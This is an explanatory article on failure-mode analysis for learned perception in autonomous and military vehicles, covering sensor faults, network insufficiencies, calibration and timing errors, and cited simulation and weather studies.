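# Failure-mode analysis for machine-learning perception in autonomous vehicles and military systems

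## What is a learned perception sensor, and what counts as a failure?

Engineers use failure-mode analysis, a part of reliability engineering, to work out the specific ways a component can fail and the causes and effects of each failure. It began with hardware such as valves, relays and circuit boards, but automated cars, aircraft and military vehicles now also depend on neural networks. A neural network is software whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions or billions of numerical parameters until its outputs roughly match a large set of examples. These vehicles usually use neural networks for perception, which means turning sensor signals into a description of the surroundings.

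A "learned perception sensor" is a physical sensor and the neural network that processes its output, treated as one unit. In a camera-based system, the camera is the enabling sensor and produces only a grid of brightness values. The network is the learned component and turns that grid into a description such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, moving left". The vehicle brakes or not based on that description.

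### From light to object list

When a car approaches someone crossing the road, light from the scene passes through the camera's lens and a Bayer filter, a mosaic of red, green and blue patches, and falls on an image sensor that converts it into electrical signals. An image signal processor then reconstructs full colour for every pixel and balances very bright against very dark areas. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists these four parts and the camera body as the five subsystems of a camera. Engineers normally write every step up to this point as explicit rules.

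The finished image goes to the network, which returns a box around each object it recognises, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Further software places the boxes in three dimensions, merges them with the results from other sensors and follows each object from one image to the next, producing the object list, or "world model". The perception chain is the whole sequence up to this list. A planner then uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts those into steering and braking.

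How much of the system is learned varies. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reproduces a typical architecture with eight computer-vision components in the perception part alone. The modules that merge sensor data and locate the vehicle may also be learned, and so may planning and control, though conventional methods exist for both. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) contrast this modular design with an end-to-end one, where a single network maps sensor signals straight to steering or torque. They judged the modular design more common in industry and government vehicles at the time. It is also easier to analyse, because an end-to-end network need not produce a list of detected objects that could be checked for a missing pedestrian.

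*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) fully documents a much smaller chain, an emergency braking system for pedestrians on country roads. The system exists only in simulation. Radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code computes the time to collision, roughly distance divided by closing speed. When that time falls below four seconds (80 metres for a car approaching a stationary pedestrian at 72 km/h), a network examines the part of the camera image where the radar detected an object. The car brakes at full force if the network recognises a pedestrian and a second check does not reject the image as unlike the training data.

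Camera and radar measure quite different things here, and other vehicles add more sensors:

- A camera records the intensity of visible light from each direction, usually in three colour bands.
- Lidar sends out laser light and derives distance from the time the reflection takes to return or from its shift in frequency.
- Radar does something similar with millimetre-length radio waves, and yields distance, angle and relative speed.
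- A thermal imager records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which depends largely on their temperature.
- An inertial unit measures the vehicle's own acceleration and rate of rotation.
- A satellite-navigation receiver measures the arrival times of signals from several satellites and computes its own position from them.

The last two provide no information about other road users, but an error in the vehicle's own position shifts every object the software places on a map.

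The planner has nothing to check the object list against. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that it must treat the world model as ground truth, so a perfectly correct planner can drive into a person whom the model omits. They call it a "hazardous internal system state" when the model differs significantly from the world. The definition excludes small differences because every model lags a little behind reality and every sensor has finite resolution.

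### Fault, error, failure

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines fault, error and failure as steps in a causal chain, which Possenti and colleagues summarise. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make an element fail. It may produce an error, a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. The error may in turn lead to a failure, where the element stops behaving as intended. Suppose the laser diode in a lidar has aged (fault). Reflections from a distant pedestrian become too weak to register, so the measured scene has a gap where the pedestrian should be (error), and the lidar no longer reports obstacles at that range as it should (failure). The lidar's failure is in turn a fault in the vehicle, where the same chain starts again.

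Suppose that the lidar is new and the sun is low. The camera meets its specification and the software has no bugs, but the network still does not detect the pedestrian. This error may lead to the pedestrian's death, even though no part had an abnormal condition that could start the chain.

Engineers therefore separate three origins of failure. A part may break or wear out. Someone may have made a mistake in the design or the code, such as a buffer overflow in the sensor's firmware. Or everything may work as built, but the design may not be good enough for the situation, which is called a functional insufficiency. ISO 26262 deals with the first two, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with the third under the name "safety of the intended functionality". ISO 21448 adds the term "triggering condition", which *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*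 (2026) paraphrases as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the example, the low sun is the triggering condition and the network's poor performance against glare is the insufficiency.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A workshop replaces a broken part, and a programmer corrects a bug. An insufficiency calls for better training data, another kind of sensor or a narrower range of permitted conditions. Adding a second copy of the same network achieves little, since both copies will tend to make the same mistake (a common-cause failure). Researchers use these terms loosely, though. Possenti and colleagues knowingly apply the word "fault" to fog and glare as well, so a count of "sensor faults" may include sensors that were working properly.

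Annotation errors also blur the border for learned components. The National Academies list these errors among the causes of poor detection. An annotator might leave out a box in a training image or assign the wrong label. This is a human mistake, but it results in a network that performs somewhat worse on certain objects, without any faulty line of code. In the finished vehicle, it therefore looks like an insufficiency.

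### Misses, false detections and slow decline

A miss is a real object that the system does not report, and a false detection is a reported object that is not there. The system may also report an object late, in the wrong place or under the wrong class. The class matters because the planner may use it to predict where the object will go. Molloy and McDermid cite misclassification as one of the factors in the US investigation of the fatal collision involving an Uber test vehicle in Tempe.

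Counting such errors requires a rule. In the lidar experiments of *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, a detection is wrong if it does not match a car that human annotators marked, and a box around a real car can count as wrong if its position or size is off. The same network scores better under a looser matching rule, so two published error rates are comparable only if they use the same rule.

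Whether a missed detection or a false one is more serious depends on the vehicle as well as on the network. Ellis and colleagues suggest that stopping for nothing is probably less harmful than hitting a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rates both severity and controllability in its hazard analysis. It rates a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It rates "ghost braking", where the vehicle brakes for a false detection, as somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. In a vehicle without a driver, the rating for a missed pedestrian no longer holds.

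Failures can also be sudden or gradual. In a sudden loss, the signal stops, which software can notice fairly easily. In gradual degradation, the signal continues but gets worse, for example when a lidar's range shrinks as its laser ages, or when dirt accumulates on its window. According to Molloy and McDermid, complete failure of a camera is now rather rare, but manufacturers control intermittent failures and processing errors less well, and faults in the analogue part are hard for software to identify during operation. The network will process a degraded image like any other. Whether a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation if perception is still trustworthy, can detect such degradation is a separate problem.

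### Why insufficiencies dominate the discussion of neural networks

Ordinary failure-analysis methods apply when the chip running a network breaks or the program around it has a bug. They work badly when the network runs exactly as trained and its output is wrong.

One difficulty is that nobody can completely specify what the network should do. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the word "pedestrian" as an example. The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" captures the intention better, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which itself needs a definition, and so on without end. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by leg, torso, arm and head, but finds each part just as impossible to specify in terms of pixels.

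In practice, the training data serve as the specification. The National Academies point out that this specification always has gaps, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs. They add that some learning methods do not reliably behave that way.

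Engineers can specify how often the network may be wrong. For the simulated emergency brake, the miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres must not exceed 7%. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. At ten images per second, each sequence lasts half a second, so the designers accept single misses but limit repeated ones within that time. These requirements do not seem to define a pedestrian, and a tester can check them only against images that somebody has already labelled.

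[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Such requirements contain no definition of a pedestrian, and a tester can check them only against images that somebody has already labelled."]

A network also returns an output for any input of the right size, including a picture of something absent from its training data. The National Academies note that existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data cover a new input well. Distance in raw pixels alone is not enough to determine this, because every image is far from every other by that measure. A network can also reach a correct answer using the wrong evidence. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

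The confidence score might seem to offer a way out, but it need not match how often the network is right. A score is calibrated if, among all detections with score *p*, a fraction *p* is correct:

P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*

Calibration is measured as an average over a mix of situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detections scored 0.9 are right 94% of the time in clear weather and 54% in fog, and that one in ten of them occurs in fog. The average is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall but far too high in fog. Molloy and McDermid add that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training.

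### Designed for, trained on, met on the road

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed a system. Distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use. A car can encounter a shift inside its design domain, because the training data may include few examples from parts of that domain. The National Academies add that shift can also occur when engineers train a network on simulated images, which differ from real ones, or when formerly rare cases become common, so that the network's weakness on them matters more. A high test score offers little protection, since it is a reliable guide only if future data resemble past data. Ellis and colleagues consider that resemblance especially doubtful in contested environments.

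Keeping the car inside its domain depends partly on perception. For example, software that detects fog with a learned component will sometimes miss it.

### Two engineering cultures

Safety engineers traditionally write requirements, divide them among components, build the components and test each against its requirement. They expect to be able to interpret and trace how each component behaves. According to the National Academies, machine-learning researchers mostly work on improving a single component's benchmark score. They do not generally use formal specifications or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists each failure mode with its causes, effects and controls. The National Academies committee found minimal interaction between the two communities.

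The committee illustrates the gap by comparing 97.0% correct classifications on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough because the first figure is measured per photograph and comes from a 2019 paper, while safety targets usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation, and one wrong image need not cause an accident. Still, no plausible conversion closes a gap of seven orders of magnitude. The committee concludes that existing learning methods alone will not reach the required error rate, so the surrounding system has to tolerate their errors. For example, it might add radar and lidar, or slow down when the camera network cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead.

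Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to machine learning. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) adopts a definition of network insufficiencies as inherent to the technology. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation whatever kind of software they write. A hand-written pedestrian detector, for example, would also need a definition of "pedestrian". They regard three problems as specific to learned components: the opacity of the models, the large changes in output that small changes in input can cause, and the need to argue that a dataset is sufficient.

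## How do the sensors themselves fail?

A vehicle's ordinary diagnostics usually detect when a sensor stops sending data, but they often miss wrong data. They check whether each frame (one image or one scan) arrived on time, whether its checksum is correct, and whether the sensor's voltage and temperature are within limits. None of these checks covers what the frame shows, so a camera with mud on its lens passes them all.

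Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, examined a vehicle camera part by part with an FMEA. They listed 35 combinations of a failure and a component, of which 8 leave the vehicle with no image and 27 give it an altered one. These counts do not show how often each failure happens, and the researchers left out the usual risk ratings because they had no credible data for them. Condensation can have either effect. It puts halos into the image when it forms on the lens, and it can stop the camera altogether when it forms inside the housing.

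Some sensor faults disappear before anyone can diagnose them. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) mentions an unstable lidar connection that fails only under certain thermal conditions, which a workshop may never reproduce. Other faults persist, and the software keeps acting on the wrong values. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri et al., 2025) reports that the Japanese lunar lander Resilience made a hard landing in June 2025 after its laser range finder began to output wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres.

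### Cameras

A pixel measures brightness by counting photons, and the count fluctuates randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day therefore has about 1% noise, and one that collects 100 at night has 10%. A longer exposure gathers more light but also smears whatever moves across the image. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, the scene shifts by 0.4 degrees, which is more than half the width of a pedestrian 40 metres away (about 0.7 degrees).

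Too much light can saturate a camera's sensor. Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, and when a low sun is in view, many pixels around it reach that limit and record plain white. No later processing can recover a pedestrian from that part of the image. Some of the light bounces between the lens elements, which creates flare (a row of bright spots) and a faint veil that lowers contrast across the whole image. At the end of a tunnel, the automatic exposure may still be set for the dark, so the road outside appears white for several frames.

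The effect of dirt or water on a lens depends on the material as well as the amount. Thin dust or mist softens the image but preserves outlines, while a raindrop bends the light and distorts the shapes behind it. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated such faults in Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They counted a safety violation when the car hit something, obstructed others, broke a traffic rule or failed to reach its destination in a scenario it had driven properly without the fault. In 100 scenarios per fault, mist on the lens caused 0.2 violations on average, raindrops about 10 and snow grains about 23. A search algorithm tuned each fault to do as much harm as possible, so these numbers can be used to compare faults but not to predict how often a car would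 commit violations on the road.

Faults inside the camera can also degrade an image. Pixels die, a nearby lidar's laser can in rare cases burn lines into the image sensor, and the image signal processor may skip a correction or get the colours wrong.

A detection network depends heavily on edges, texture and colour. Blur and noise weaken the edges, which lowers the confidence score, and the network misses the object if the score falls below the threshold. A colour error may instead make the network misread an object it still detects. When Tian and colleagues shifted the white balance towards red, Apollo classified green traffic lights as red and stopped at the junction. With a shift towards yellow, it classified yellow lights as green and drove on.

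### An early experiment with damaged images

Ceccarelli and Secci also measured how their camera failures affect detectors. They wrote software that imitates the failures in photographs and applied 130 variants to about 500 street scenes from KITTI, a public dataset from Karlsruhe. They then ran six car detectors on the altered images. Four of the detectors use a single camera and two use a stereo pair. For the stereo detectors, the researchers damaged only one of the two images.

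Their score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100%. It combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real cars found) across all confidence thresholds. On clean images, the four single-camera detectors scored between 86% and 89%.

Some faults that look severe had little effect. Five hundred dead pixels lowered the most sensitive detector's score by four points, and the single-camera detectors still averaged 84% to 88% with simulated dirt. Raindrops lowered their averages to between 67% and 74%, and the worst pattern of drops lowered their scores to between 21% and 41%. Flare lowered these detectors' scores by 27 to 32 points.

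Other faults nearly disabled the networks, though a person would still have recognised the cars, so how bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how a network will perform on it. At a blur of ten by ten pixels, no detector stayed above 60%. Wrong colours from a failed Bayer filter pushed most of them below 10%, and Ceccarelli and Secci point out that none had trained on altered colours. At its strongest and with blur added, chromatic aberration (coloured fringes that a camera's processor normally removes) left the single-camera detectors between 1% and 14%.

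In a second experiment, a network steered a simulated car using one front camera and a speed reading. It made 2,700 drives, 150 with clean images and 150 with each of 17 faults. The car had 4 collisions when the images were clean, 5 when they had one dead pixel and 6 when they had faint stripes. Strong blur, noise, condensation, a cracked lens and a black image gave the worst results. Most collisions happened in turns. Some drives with a black image succeeded because the car rolled straight ahead and nothing stood in its way, so a test that counted only completed trips would have recorded them as passes.

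These results are now mainly of historical interest. The detectors date from 2016 to 2020, the detection test covered only cars, and raindrops overlaid on a photograph do not move or run as real drops do.

### Lidar

The reflection of a lidar pulse from an object 100 metres away returns after 667 nanoseconds, and its strength follows roughly this rule:

received power ∝ emitted power × reflectivity × e^(−2αr) / r²

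Here *r* is the distance and α describes how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. Clear air has an α close to zero. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, α is about 0.015 per metre, so an object at 50 metres returns 22% of the light it would in clear air, and one at 100 metres returns only 5%. If the reflection is too weak for the detector, the point is missing from the scan. Dark or absorbent surfaces go undetected for the same reason, and on a wet road the ground can also be missing from the scan.

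The fog also reflects some of the light straight back. A droplet reflects very little, but the returned signal is divided by *r*², so nearby droplets can return enough light that the lidar may register points in empty air a few metres ahead. Snowflakes and the spray behind a lorry have the same effect. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates these effects. Its simulated fog removes lidar points depending on their range and weakens the rest, its rain removes points at random and shifts others slightly, and its snow adds false ones.

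A lidar whose ageing laser diode has lost half its power keeps 1/√2, or 71%, of its maximum range under the rule above. A range of 200 metres falls to 141, but every point the lidar still delivers is correct. Possenti and colleagues also list detectors that lose sensitivity and add spurious points, worn scanners that cover a narrower field, failing timing electronics that drop whole frames, and firmware that filters out valid detections. They categorise combinations, such as a worn scanner in fog, separately because the joint effect may exceed the sum of the two.

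The network has to recognise an object from the pattern of lidar points on it, and a distant object has few points. A lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically puts about 14 points on an adult at 100 metres. If fog removes two-thirds of them, four or five remain, and the network will probably detect the person late or not at all. A cluster of false points close ahead can make the car brake when nothing is there.

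### Radar

Car radars work at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. These waves pass through fog and dust almost undisturbed, but their length limits how finely the radar can separate directions. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, this is 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees, which spans 3.9 metres at 100 metres. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes can therefore merge into one echo, unless they differ in speed or distance.

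Radar also picks up unwanted echoes, known as clutter, from the road surface, guard rails and manhole covers. Many car radars measure height poorly, so a stopped car and a sign above the road can produce similar echoes. Designers therefore often suppress echoes from stationary objects, which prevents needless braking at bridges but can also suppress the echo from a vehicle that has broken down in the lane.

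Multipath causes false radar detections. Part of the signal reaches a car by way of a guard rail or a tunnel wall, and the delayed echo makes the radar report a second object in the wrong place. This ghost moves with the real car at a plausible speed, so it may be tracked as another vehicle.

Possenti and colleagues found comparatively little research on radar hardware failures, and the hardware model they cite is of an airborne radar. A failed antenna element changes the beam and makes the measured angles less accurate, and a film of water or dirt on the cover weakens the signal. Loss of transmitted power does less harm in a radar than in a lidar. The radar signal spreads out on its way to the object and again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, and a radar transmitting at half power keeps 84% of its range.

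### Thermal imagers

A thermal imager can distinguish an object from its background only if the two emit different amounts of radiation. Near room temperature, one degree changes the emission by only 1% to 2%. On a cold night a pedestrian stands out brightly, but on a hot afternoon the asphalt may be as warm as skin and warmer than clothing. Around sunrise and sunset, surfaces that heat and cool at different rates pass through the same temperature, and the contrast between them briefly disappears. Engineers call this thermal crossover. Rain has a similar effect because it cools everything to about the same temperature.

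The imager works normally throughout, and the network receives a valid but nearly uniform image. The contrast can also reverse, making a person appear darker than the road. A network trained on images from winter nights may then miss a pedestrian whose outline is still clear.

Ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths that most thermal imagers use (8 to 14 micrometres), so they have to sit outside the windscreen, where they collect water and dirt. Many low-cost models also close a shutter from time to time to correct differences between their pixels. This freezes the image for a fraction of a second, which causes outdated detections unless the software accounts for it.

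### Inertial units and satellite receivers

Software adds up an inertial unit's acceleration readings to get speed and then position, so any constant error in the readings also adds up. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after a time *t*. If *b* is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, the position error is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. An error in the measured rotation turns the computed heading and pushes the computed position sideways. These errors change with temperature and age, and each individual reading looks normal.

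Vehicles therefore correct the drift with other measurements, often from satellite navigation. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a satellite by 3 metres. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to work out its own clock error as well as its position. In a tunnel, the receiver loses the signals and reports the loss at once, but the drift grows from then on. A vehicle travelling at 72 km/h takes one minute to pass through a 1.2-kilometre tunnel, and in that time the unit above would drift by 18 metres without help from wheel sensors or a map.

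Satellite positioning can fail less obviously in streets between tall buildings. The buildings block the satellites to the left and right, and the remaining ones fix the position along the street much better than the position across it, which determines the lane. The receiver may also lose a satellite's direct signal and pick up only a reflection from a façade. The measured distance is then too long by the length of the detour, often tens of metres, and the computed position can jump to the next street. An attacker can cause the same loss of signal with a jammer.

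If the software has the vehicle's position wrong, it may place a parked car in the vehicle's lane on the map or look for a traffic light in the wrong part of the image.

### Calibration and timing

The object list can be wrong even when every sensor's signal is flawless, because the software also has to know where each sensor points and when it took each measurement. Vibration, heat, hitting a kerb or a careless repair can turn a sensor on its mount. If it turns sideways by an angle θ, an object at distance *r* appears displaced by *r* × tan θ. A turn of 1 degree displaces an object at 100 metres by 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane. The software may then place a car from the next lane partly in the vehicle's own lane, or a stopped car ahead partly outside it. At 10 metres, the same fault makes objects appear displaced by only 17 centimetres, so a quick test in a garage may not reveal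 it.

Tilting a camera up or down causes errors in distance instead. Some single-camera systems estimate an object's distance from the point where it touches the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, the base of a car 50 metres ahead is 1.7 degrees below the horizon. A tilt error of half a degree can reduce the measured angle to 1.2 degrees, and the software then places the car at 70 metres.

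Timing errors have much the same effect. If a car is closing at 30 m/s, a frame that arrives 100 milliseconds late shows it three metres too far away. If a camera and a lidar are 50 milliseconds out of sync while the vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second, their data are 1 degree apart, as if one of them had moved on its mount. Possenti and colleagues also describe timing errors that arise inside the sensor, when overloaded processors output outdated target lists or software puts frames in the wrong order. A diagnostic can easily detect a missing frame, but not a late one if its timestamp is also wrong.

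Simulations suggest that these errors deserve as much attention as missed objects. Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights and, in about half of them, falsified the information that perception passes to the vehicle's control software. Latency, angular drift, missed objects and phantom objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift in position did not, although it reduced the distance to other vehicles. Because the researchers altered perception's output, the findings do not depend on which sensor caused the error, but they cover only one type of junction.

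How much a misalignment matters depends on what the vehicle uses the sensor for. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, a rotated lidar led to violations in an average of 95 out of 100 scenarios, compared with 0.6 for a rotated camera. Apollo relies on its lidar for the distance and position of obstacles, and the lidar data can compensate for a slightly rotated camera. The team then tested a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They reproduced 82% of the violations they had selected from the simulation for a rotated lidar and 60% of those for a partly covered camera lens.

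### Recent measurements in bad weather and at night

Most current measurements concern cameras in bad weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them on real photographs of other conditions. They measured average precision, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, using a looser matching rule (50% overlap) than the KITTI test. Compared with clear daylight, the score fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and 0% to 3% in fog.

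The averages give all four classes equal weight, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m, which had the best score in daylight, scored 54% lower at night over all classes and 27% lower over cars and people alone. In fog, scores for people fell by 9% to 13%, but higher scores on 23 buses largely offset this in the average. The clear images also come from a different dataset than the others, with different streets and cameras, which accounts for an unknown part of the differences in scores.

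The networks had also never trained on night images, so the study cannot separate the effect of the degraded signal from that of distribution shift. A manufacturer would include such images in training and would presumably lose less performance at night, but training cannot recover light that never reached the sensor.

Average precision is a poor measure of the risk to a pedestrian in front of a particular car. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, whereas a vehicle runs at one threshold, with a definite miss rate. It also notes that the real test sets are small, with only 101 images in one well-known fog collection. Mahin and colleagues do report recall, with YOLO11m finding 55% of the labelled people in clear daylight and 36% at night, though a different threshold would change both figures.

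They also checked whether the confidence scores matched how often the detections were right. For the three YOLO networks, the average gap stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. For DETR, a detector of a different design, it grew from 0.44 in clear daylight to 0.58 at night. These gaps don't account for missed pedestrians, who have no box and therefore no score, so a network can be well calibrated on everything it reports and still miss most of the people at night.

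There is much less evidence on broken hardware. Possenti and colleagues note that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and include few internal, calibration or firmware faults. They have published software with 94 routines that imitate such faults in recordings from cameras, lidars and radars. So far they have shown how the imitated faults change the signals, but they have not measured how much worse a detector performs as a result.

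The table covers the main sensor failures. Its last column refers only to ordinary checks (data arrival, checksum, voltage, temperature and built-in self-tests), and its entries describe typical cases because products differ.

| Sensor | Cause | Effect on the signal | Effect on perception | Do ordinary diagnostics detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low sun, flare | White areas, low contrast | Misses near the light source | No |
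| Camera | Darkness | Noise, motion blur | Misses, especially of people | No |
| Camera | Drops, dirt or ice on the lens | Hidden or distorted areas | Misses, wrong shapes | Usually not |
| Camera | Dead pixels | Isolated dots | Usually small | Often |
| Camera | Failed processor or power supply | No image | No detections | Yes |
| Lidar | Fog, snow, spray | Lost distant points, false near ones | Late detection, phantom obstacles | No |
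| Lidar | Ageing laser | Shorter range | Late detection | Only if the unit measures its laser power |
| Radar | Multipath | Delayed extra echoes | Ghost vehicles | No |
| Radar | Clutter, coarse angles | Merged or suppressed echoes | Missed stationary or adjacent vehicles | No |
| Thermal imager | Object as warm as its background | Low contrast | Misses | No |
| Inertial unit | Constant measurement error | Growing position error | Objects shifted on the map | Usually not |
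| Satellite receiver | Tunnel, blocked sky | Too few signals | Position lost | Yes |
| Satellite receiver | Reflected signals | Distances too long | Vehicle in the wrong lane or street | Often not |
| Any | Sensor turned on its mount | Valid data, wrong direction | Position error that grows with distance | No |
| Any | Late data | Outdated measurements | Moving objects in old positions | Only if the timestamps are right |

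## How can perception fail when every sensor works?

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian in plain view even on a clear day, with a clean lens and a sharp image. The error then arises in the network or in the software that turns the network's output into the object list. Errors in either place can also cause false detections, tracks that break off and restart, late or overconfident outputs, and mistakes in an object's class, position or speed.

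### From image to error

A typical camera detector can lose a real pedestrian at each step of its processing. Many systems first shrink the image to save computing time. If a camera spreads 60 degrees over 1,920 pixels, an adult 100 metres away is about 31 pixels tall, and only about 10 after a threefold reduction, which leaves the network little detail to work with. The detector then divides the image into a grid and computes candidate boxes with scores for each cell. Software drops the candidates that score below a threshold. Where several boxes overlap strongly, it keeps only the highest-scoring one, because they usually surround the same object. When one person walks partly behind another, the software may therefore delete one of their two boxes as a duplicate.

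Missing labels can also cause missed detections, because training treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background and penalises the network for detecting a person there. If annotators regularly skipped people behind parked cars, the network will tend to miss such people on the road.

False detections come from patterns that resemble an object, such as a poster of a person, a reflection in a shop window or a dark shadow on the road. They are more likely if the training data contained few images of such patterns. Developers can suppress them by raising the confidence score required for a detection, but this makes the system miss more real objects. If a real pedestrian scores 0.45 and a shadow scores 0.50, no threshold can accept the pedestrian and reject the shadow.

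Wrong classes and misplaced confidence often have a common origin. Many networks compute a raw score *z* for each class on a fixed list and convert these scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities that always add up to 1, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. With three classes and raw scores of 4, 0 and 0, the leading class gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2), or 96%. A network trained before electric scooters became common could label a rider as a pedestrian with a probability that high, and the planner would then predict walking speed. Training also tends to inflate the probabilities, because the usual procedure keeps rewarding a higher probability for the right class even after the network picks that class.

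Training data can cause position errors. A network that estimates distance from a single camera relies partly on the usual size of objects. If it was trained mostly on adults 1.7 metres tall, it may mistake a 1.1-metre child 20 metres ahead for an adult about 31 metres away.

Tracking software usually estimates an object's speed by comparing its positions in successive frames. If each position has a random error σ, the speed computed from two positions a time *T* apart has an error of about √2 × σ / *T*. With σ at 20 centimetres and frames 0.1 seconds apart, the error is 2.8 m/s, twice walking speed. With positions two seconds apart, the error falls to 0.14 m/s. Radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the sensor, so it helps little with someone crossing the road.

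The tracker estimates an object's speed from its past positions, so a flickering detection interrupts the estimate. Many networks process each frame separately, and small differences between frames can push an object's score above and below the detection threshold. If the object is missing for several frames, the tracker drops it and has to estimate its speed from scratch when it reappears.

Late output is usually caused by the vehicle's computer. A crowded street produces more candidate boxes to process, other programs share the same chip, and the chip may slow down when it gets hot. Some delay is added deliberately to filter out false detections. A tracker may wait until an object has appeared in three frames, which adds 0.2 seconds at ten frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that time.

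To make a network fast enough for the car, developers often remove some of its connections or round its numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If these cover the range from 0 to 25.5, they are 0.1 apart, and a weak signal of 0.04, perhaps from a distant or half-hidden person, is rounded to zero. The car therefore runs a slightly different network from the one the developers trained, and test results for the original do not fully apply to it.

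### Rating the weaknesses

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* sorts the underlying weaknesses into five categories:

- Generalisation: the network performs poorly on inputs unlike its training data.
- Efficiency: it needs so much computation that results arrive late, or that developers shrink it at the cost of accuracy.
- Explainability: developers cannot trace how an output came about, so a failure mode may stay hidden.
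- Plausibility: it gives high confidence to outputs that contradict physics or common sense, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.
- Robustness: small changes to the input, including changes that an attacker designs, alter the output.

Some of these weaknesses come from biased data or poor labels, which developers can often correct. Others are inherent in how neural networks work and are harder to remove.

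The researchers rated the categories for a camera-based system in a car that drives itself at least part of the time. They used the hazard analysis from ISO 26262, which covers how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could still prevent the accident. They also used a method from security engineering that rates an attack's impact and feasibility. For security, they rated generalisation and robustness as high risks, explainability and plausibility as medium, and efficiency as medium or low. For safety, they considered the impact of implausible output relatively low.

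The researchers ran no experiment. They acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The ratings depend heavily on assumptions. For implausible output, the researchers judged that a driver could possibly regain control after a false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre, whereas the designers of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, rated braking for a false detection as almost uncontrollable. The five categories are still useful as a checklist of causes.

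### Injecting errors into a simulated car

In the junction simulation by Nascimento and colleagues, a car starts 250 metres from the junction and has to cross a one-way street. Five cars with the right of way are accelerating to 54 km/h on that street. The car's control software predicts the gaps in the traffic, chooses the nearest one it can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the speed to arrive in the middle of it. The object list comes from the simulator's true positions, with some ordinary measurement error added. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings as a baseline. In another 9,661 runs, they also activated a module that could insert one of six errors between perception and control.

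| Error | What the module changed | Odds of a collision compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removed one crossing car | 5.20 |
| Blind region | Removed every car in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Rotated the cars' positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| Phantom | Added a car that was not there | 2.23 |
| Latency | Delayed the object list by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 |
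| Linear drift | Changed the cars' distances from the junction by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

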